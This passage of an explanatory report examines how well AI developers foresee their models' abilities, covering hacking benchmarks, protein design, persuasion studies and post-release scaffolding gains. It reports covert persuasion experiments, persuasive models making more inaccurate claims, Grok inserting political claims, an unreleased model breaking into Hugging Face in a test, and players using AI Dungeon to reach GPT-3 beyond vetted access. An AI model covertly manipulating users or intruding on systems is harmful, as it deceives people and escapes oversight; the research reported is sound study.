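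There is better evidence that the size of the improvement was unexpected, at least outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead corresponds to tasks nearly three times as long as expected, although the index doesn't measure task length directly. Forecasters had already underestimated hacking progress in 2025.

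Less is known about what Anthropic's own staff expected. Carlini and colleagues write that the abilities emerged very quickly. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very strong in general, and the company was concerned enough to spend 24 hours checking its behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic may well have expected a powerful model without knowing that hacking would stand out, but outsiders would need its internal forecasts to know.

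### The sceptics

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was a remarkable advance. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that releasing GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. If Mythos Preview only continued an existing trend, anyone could have predicted its capabilities by extrapolating that trend, and Anthropic's plans would hardly matter to the prediction.

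Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also so easy for both models that they couldn't reveal a difference. On newer, harder benchmarks, Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits.

The sceptics have a stronger case about finding flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The developers of curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries in the world, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

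Together, 21 other organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. The maintainers' reports do suggest that Mythos Preview wasted less of their time because it raised few false alarms.

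The size of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at finding flaws in Firefox depends on how the flaws are counted. Mozilla fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found, more than twelve times the 22 from Opus 4.6. However, The Next Web explains that 271 is the number of individual defects, whereas Mozilla's formal security notice for that release has only 41 entries, some of which combine several defects. Ben Asher and colleagues' figure of 22 refers to formal entries, so on that count the improvement was less than twofold. Mozilla also said that it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

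AISI found in its own tests that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, so marketing can't explain that improvement, and the sceptics are wrong to call it ordinary. They may well be right that the model's progress in finding flaws was ordinary. Anthropic was already selling help with finding flaws but had not announced exploiting them as a goal, which suggests that it is hard to predict a model's abilities from its developer's goals.

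### Two routes to protein design

Proteins are chains of small molecules (amino acids) that often fold into a particular shape. Biologists want to design new ones to use as medicines. OpenAI has tried this both with a model it built for the purpose and with its general-purpose models.

The specialised model was GPT-4b micro. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), the company made it by further training a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences. Scientists at Retro Biosciences, a startup in which Sam Altman has invested, then used it to improve two of the proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells.

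More than 30% of the model's suggestions for the first protein, SOX2, worked better than the natural version, even though they differed from it by over 100 amino acids on average. Traditional searches typically succeed less than 10% of the time. For the second protein, KLF4, the success rate was nearly 50%, whereas human experts who changed one amino acid at a time had managed one success in 19. The company had trained the model for protein engineering, so these results were a capability it intended to produce.

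OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reported that general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs bound to each of five target proteins. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%.

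GPT-6 did better when it had an existing protein to work from. In a second experiment, it rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound to their targets. On MotifBench, a computer test of protein design, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. The MotifBench designs still need testing in a laboratory.

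GPT-4b micro's higher success rates don't prove that it is the better designer. Retro's scientists gave it natural proteins to improve, and a success meant outperforming an existing protein. In its first experiment, GPT-6.2 had to invent a protein to fit a target, and a success meant that the laboratory detected binding. GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models, so it is hard to say how much of the 10.9% was its own work.

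OpenAI explains GPT-6's ability to design proteins much as Anthropic explains its models' ability to hack. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), published on a Japanese news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that the models' reasoning and code suggest they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. In one case that 凤凰网 describes, the model proposed how a new protein might attach to a receptor, then wrote and ran a program to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. OpenAI had developed this programming skill mainly to sell coding tools, but it was also useful for biology.

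Other research also suggests that broad ability helps with specialised biology. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a general model with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model trained on the same biological data in less fluent wording. The general model scored 78.14 on a test about how proteins fluoresce, and the specialised model scored 2.57. On a test of what proteins do, they scored 72.70 and 19.79. The general model was also larger, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from its broader training.

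Transfer can also be negative, when training for one skill makes a model worse at others. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a general language model to produce protein structures. Its accuracy on 350 general exam questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. A company that concentrates on one ability may therefore lose others without noticing, and precision and recall would reflect the loss only if the lost ability was on the company's list.

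The evidence that a capability was unplanned is weaker for GPT-6's protein design than for Mythos Preview's exploits. OpenAI uses "intrinsic" to mean that the models can generate designs without calling on a specialised biology model, which doesn't rule out training for the task. Protein work had also been a public aim of the company since GPT-4b micro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* presents another purpose-built model, for life sciences research including protein engineering, which became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-6's predecessor, a general model, already excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows.

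Whether protein design counts as a declared ability therefore depends on which of OpenAI's projects the scorer includes. The company had declared it as a goal more than a year before the GPT-6 results, but a scorer who considered only general-purpose models might have left it out. Including the specialised projects gives better warning, because they show which skills OpenAI would welcome in its general models and is likely to test for.

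## Persuasion: an ability that came with helpful conversation

Companies train chatbots to give fluent, informative answers that respond to what the user has just said. Persuading someone takes nearly the same skills. Suppose a user asks why a city might charge people to drive into its centre. A helpful model gives the main reasons, with figures and examples, and if the user objects that the charge would hurt poorer drivers, it explains how a discount could work. A model told to persuade the user can write much the same answer and only has to leave out the opposing arguments.

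Ordinary chatbot training does seem to be enough to make a model persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models on 100,000 general conversations that had no persuasive purpose. When the researchers then told the models to argue for a political position, people's opinions moved towards it. Models trained with more computing power moved opinions further.

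### A danger that OpenAI expected

Persuasion did not take the industry by surprise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite a post from 2023 in which Sam Altman predicted that AI would surpass humans at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence. That December, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its safety framework and made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act autonomously. The framework defined four levels of risk:

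| Level | How persuasive the model's output can be |
|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
| Medium | Like an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person |
| High | Like "a country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest |

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation with a single voter, and that a model could make it almost free. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if the model rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

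These documents describe persuasion as a danger, not a selling point. It is harder to tell whether any company trained for it because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the leading companies keep their post-training methods secret. A company that rewards answers people like may also unintentionally reward persuasive ones. As far as the public record shows, companies did not plan for their models to be persuasive, but at least one clearly foresaw that they would be.

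### What makes a model more persuasive

The 2025 experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, or by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

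GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it could talk with people than when they only read a 200-word message it had written. This is one reason to think the ability comes from training models to converse, not just from training them to write well.

The researchers could also compare several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
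| OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of many draft replies, open models | +2.3 |
| The same method, companies' own models | +0.6 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (possibly chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 |

The second row matters most for predicting abilities from a company's intent. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, and differed only in how OpenAI had post-trained them. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a 3.5-point gain would take roughly 150 times as much computing power (10^(3.5/1.6)). The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. OpenAI may have been trying to make GPT-4o more pleasant or more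 informative, but nobody outside the company can tell which change made it more persuasive.

The third row is a case of outsiders making a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the scoring model picked the one it rated highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The developer of an open model therefore can't determine how persuasive it will be, because others can make it more persuasive later.

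This was a small effort compared with training a frontier model, but the researchers still had to pay tens of thousands of people to talk to chatbots. Their scoring model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through a service OpenAI offers to customers, so the full set-up wouldn't run on a laptop, though the small Llama model might. Changing the instructions takes much less work. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

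Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Simply telling a model to be persuasive worked better than instructions based on well-known persuasion techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values. Personal information helped only a little, adding no more than a point however it was used, although many people have worried that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person's psychology.

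More of those claims were then false. An automated check, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims across all the experiments as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version.

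The researchers then estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. The resulting model would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims, compared with 0.9 in the average condition (16.0% of 5.6 claims).

The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. A model told to make information up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods probably appear because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones. An accurate model can also be persuasive, so a company that checked only for lying would miss much of the ability.

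### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and published their plans before collecting the data. They used general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and gave them instructions but no extra training in persuasion. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

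The first three experiments measured changes in political opinion:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The list of issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
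| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best of them won £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

To coach the debaters, the researchers let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved by only one point, which is small enough to be due to chance.

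Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI normally wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of less than two points either way.

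These limits cut the number of factual claims the AI made from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often the partner actually had.

The researchers limited the AI's speed and the length of its answers at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Either way, the AI's advantage comes from qualities companies want for other reasons, since a chatbot that knows a great deal and answers immediately is more useful for homework, cooking and tax questions. A company could remove most of the chatbot's advantage over expert debaters by making it slow and brief, but few customers would want that.

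The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

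Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, so a friend or a canvasser at the door might still do better than AI.

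### Persuasion in everyday use

All these participants had agreed to discuss a particular issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views while helping them with other things. They built a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

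In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of covert argument would have moved the result by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people the chatbot was supposed to influence never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. They had also chosen an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade. Other subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances, such as abortion, which came up in 0.04% of conversations.

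Covert persuasion had a smaller effect than the open conversation only partly because it reached fewer people. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. The effects of many covert mentions had time to fade before the researchers measured them, whereas they measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

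Even with this cautious approach, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more users.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, but they don't show that the models lack the ability to persuade. In a separate test, both models behind their chatbot substantially changed people's views on basic income in one open conversation. A determined company could also go beyond a hidden instruction, for example by training its model to persuade. Persuading someone who is willing to talk is a capability, but the number of voters a model would sway also depends on who talks to it and about what.

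### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework. The new version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also lists research categories, which are dangers that OpenAI considers worth studying although they don't yet qualify for tracking. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, but not persuasion, to that list.

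OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible way to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, impossible to bring about in the same way without frontier AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

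OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but didn't specify which ones it fails. Persuasion more likely fails the definition of severe harm than the measurability requirement, because researchers had been measuring it for years. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI warned that a highly persuasive model could "dramatically affect elections", but a manipulated election may kill nobody, and the damage has no obvious price. If that is the reason, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list because it had changed what it counts as severe, not because it had found its models less persuasive than it feared.

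OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where content came from, and it supports laws on this. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI promised to handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The last two measures concern what customers do with a model, not how persuasive it is. OpenAI said it would continue to study persuasion, but it no longer committed to testing each major model for it or to holding back a model that was too persuasive.

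Fortune (2025) collected reactions. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its usage restrictions, rather than a core risk. Krishna added that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company more generally of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

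The more persuasive version of GPT-4o dates from March 27, 2025, and unfortunately OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion less than three weeks later. Under the old framework, OpenAI would at least have had to discuss the later results. A Medium rating meant that a model was about as persuasive as a conversation with a typical person, and by 2026 AI was clearly better at persuasion than typical people and even champion debaters. It is hard to say whether that would have qualified as High, because that rating referred to a "country-wide change agent" and OpenAI never explained how to recognise one.

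Persuasion partly returned in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four risks. For the other three, OpenAI describes levels of ability that a model might reach. It describes none for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may deal with the risks of manipulation better than testing the models beforehand.

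OpenAI's main framework is changing again. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two events prompted the rewrite, both related to hacking. One was the possibility of Astra reaching the critical level for cybersecurity, and the other was that an unreleased model broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it referred to the framework.

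### What happens when nobody sells or tests the ability

An ability that a company doesn't sell can still grow, because it depends on skills the company does sell. It can also change suddenly without anyone at the company noticing. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o probably affected its persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would have. The public learned of this from researchers at universities and the UK's AI Security Institute. If those researchers had tested only one version of GPT-4o, the change might have gone unnoticed.

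Forecasting from outside research is also harder, because researchers test different models in different years, with different participants and issues, so their results are hard to combine into a trend. A company that runs the same persuasion test on every model can extrapolate from its scores, as OpenAI did for coding. OpenAI's list of dangers to watch included persuasion in 2024 but not in 2025, so someone relying on the later list would have had no warning about it, even though the evidence was getting stronger.

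OpenAI's preference for monitoring is still partly justified. A test before release can measure how persuasive a model is in a conversation, but Velez and colleagues found that harm depends just as much on how often such conversations happen, and a company can only observe that once people are using the model. Fake accounts that use ChatGPT to argue with thousands of voters may also leave a recognisable pattern in OpenAI's records.

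Monitoring doesn't work for open models, because people can run them on their own computers. The experiment with Llama showed that such models can also be made more persuasive. Monitoring also doesn't protect users from the company that does it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were so out of place that people noticed, but a subtler bias could last longer. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers have become more political. These audits could catch a company that slants its chatbot's answers, but they wouldn't measure how well the model could persuade someone if a customer told it to.

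## Abilities discovered after release

When a company announces a model, it can describe only what its staff and testers have seen the model do. Users then try things that nobody at the company tried, and programmers connect the model to new software. The model's known capabilities can therefore keep growing even if the model never changes.

| What people change | Who can do it | What the developer controls if the model runs on its servers |
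|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Any user | Refusals, filters and account bans |
| Number of attempts or thinking time | Anyone who can pay | Prices and usage limits |
| Tools and scaffolds | Any programmer | Its terms of use, and the tools in its own products |
| Further training (fine-tuning) | Customers, if the developer offers it | Which models it offers for training, and on what data |
| Other systems that work with the model | Anyone with access to both | Only its own part |

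A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and selects its input at each step. The only change in the table that needs the developer's cooperation is fine-tuning a model kept on the developer's own servers.

### AI Dungeon

In AI Dungeon, an online game by the Utah startup Latitude, players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. AI Dungeon's post *Dragon Model Upgrade*, which announced a version built on GPT-3, describes several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning on data from the game. The declared purpose was to tell adventure stories.

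Ganguli and colleagues describe how players got a fantasy game to produce text on any topic. This gave the players back-door access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities, which OpenAI otherwise offered only to customers it had vetted.

In an August 2020 thread, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton noted that people were using AI Dungeon to test GPT-3 (nickwalton00, 2020). To prevent backdoor access, Latitude had the older GPT-2 write the first passage whenever a player invented their own scenario. One user replied that they were seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from OpenAI's official interface.

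Walton also warned that the game was a poor test of GPT-3. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, blocked some of its output and limited its input to about the last 1,000 tokens of a story. The players' experiments therefore probably understated what GPT-3 could do. Fine-tuning had made the model more likely to write about dragons, but it could still write about other things.

### What cheap additions were worth in 2023

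Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured improvements of this kind on a common scale. They collected published results on prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. For each, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C and given one of these additions performs as well as a plain model trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

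On mathematical word problems, for example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters beat the version with 175 billion when it wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model picked the most promising one. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so this method improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the second model took about 0.05% as much computing power as the original training, but producing each answer took roughly 200 times as much as before.

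Most of the additions improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the industry increases training compute about fivefold each year. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so far more people could afford it than could train a frontier model.

These gains were mostly narrow. A calculator helps a model with sums but not with history, whereas more training improves nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Companies have since built many of these additions, such as step-by-step reasoning and web search, into their products, so newer measurements are a better guide to how much outsiders can still gain.

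### The same model with a bigger budget

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more computing power than testers usually allow. They measured the budget in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report the average gains:

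| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

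The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Models could also submit many answers, and in half the runs the researchers gave feedback on whether each answer was right, which ordinary users often can't do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

Extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Hacking is a good example, because a model can test whether an exploit runs. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours, at 80% success. With 50 million tokens, the figure rose to about 14 hours. The larger token budget alone produced this sevenfold increase, which would take about 13 months at AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months.

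Newer models also make better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A tester who keeps the old limit will therefore underestimate the newest models the most. Falling prices may also put a run that only a government can afford today within a hobbyist's budget in two years.

### The same model in different software

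ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was "puzzled" by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol played. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, the oldest history. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, as it already does in ChatGPT. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

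The next model showed a similar gap. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. The better run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

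Outsiders can make changes this large too. A startup called Poetiq built software that repeatedly improves a model's answers, and ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that it raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that the harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%.

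Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller effects in coding than these cases show. They ran seven models in three popular harnesses, then repeated many of these runs with nothing changed. On their larger set of tasks, where they tested four of the models, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within five points. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered about as many results as repeating the run.

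The results are compatible, because Liu and Han compared mature products with one another, while the standard ARC harness was deliberately basic. Once a model has a competent harness, switching to another usually adds little. But one harness, OpenCode, scored eight to nine points lower than the others with one model, and 14 points higher than one of them with a different model. A developer who tests a model in only one harness could miss such a difference.

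It isn't clear whether these gaps shrink as models improve. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long material, weaker models usually gained more from a harness. The best harness raised Qwen3.8-27B from 0% to 38.5% but GPT-5.6 Sol only from 60% to 68%, and one harness cut Sol's score on one task from 44% to 0%. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold, but found otherwise. On the harder questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points across three scaffolds once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. One scaffold had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

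A model can also get its scaffold from a stronger model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model studied a type of task, such as working out what one person believes about another's beliefs, and wrote a scaffold for a weaker model. With it, the weaker model performed closer to the level of much stronger models. A developer can't test for this at release if the model that will write the scaffold doesn't exist yet.

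### Finding an ability or adding one

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether a better harness lets a model solve new problems or just solve the same ones more often. On LawBench problems that required predicting criminal charges, an improved harness raised a small open model's success rate on a single attempt by 25 percentage points. With 64 attempts per problem, the gain shrank to three points, with the model solving 53 of the 100 problems at least once using the old harness and 56 using the new one.

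Improving the harness could help more when the model had to look things up. One question depended on who had produced the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, the model repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. With the improved harness, it searched for a name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) also gives a mathematical reason to expect scaffolds to add some abilities that a model lacks alone. It shows that, under an assumption from complexity theory, a scaffold that carries out a search can let a model compute things it can't compute alone with a short chain of reasoning. In the paper's experiments, larger models and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap.

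A developer could have discovered most of the LawBench gain before release by giving the model 64 attempts, much as OpenAI did with Codex. An ability that depends on a new tool or source of information is harder to predict, because someone has to think of using it first.

### Open weights and company servers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain it. Other developers keep the parameters private and let customers send requests to their servers. AI Dungeon used both kinds of model, one after the other.

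The first version of the game ran on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released openly. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), players noticed early on that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude could add filters, but OpenAI could not see or stop what players did with GPT-2 because the model did not run on OpenAI's servers.

From July 2020, Latitude's game AI Dungeon also used GPT-3, which OpenAI ran as a service. In April 2021, OpenAI learned from a new monitoring system that some players were prompting the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI demanded immediate action and required Latitude to use its filters.

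That control was real but slow and clumsy. The GPT-3 version had been running for about nine months, and OpenAI had exempted Latitude from filters that most customers had to use. Players complained that Latitude's new moderation system flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and many objected to staff reading their private stories.

A company that serves a model can thus enforce its limits on use, though imperfectly, by watching for misuse, closing accounts and changing the model. The licence of an open-weight model can set the same limits, but its developer can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. The developer also doesn't decide what others add to the model. The winners of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) used a small open-source model that plays the contest's puzzle games by writing and running Python code. That use was harmless, but people can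 just as easily build on an open model for purposes its developer would oppose.

### Does testing now catch the surprises?

Companies may now discover most unexpected abilities before release. OpenAI published GPT-3 without a programming test, but Anthropic and OpenAI noticed the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra before the public could use either model. Companies also let outsiders such as AISI test some models early.

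The coding results also support this reply, since a bigger budget or a different good harness usually made little difference. When developers have tested an ability for years with good tools, their score at release is probably close to what users will get from the same model.

That is good evidence for a few well-studied abilities, but it doesn't show that testing catches most surprises. Nobody has a complete list of the abilities people discovered after release, so nobody can calculate the share that tests caught. Persuasion is a reason for caution, because outside researchers were the ones who showed how much more persuasive GPT-4o had become.

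Even hacking tests stop when the budget runs out, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the AI Security Institute's limit of 100 million tokens. In earlier tests, the institute had found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If going from 50 to 100 million tokens adds three percentage points, the next three points take another 100 million tokens, and the three after that take another 200 million.

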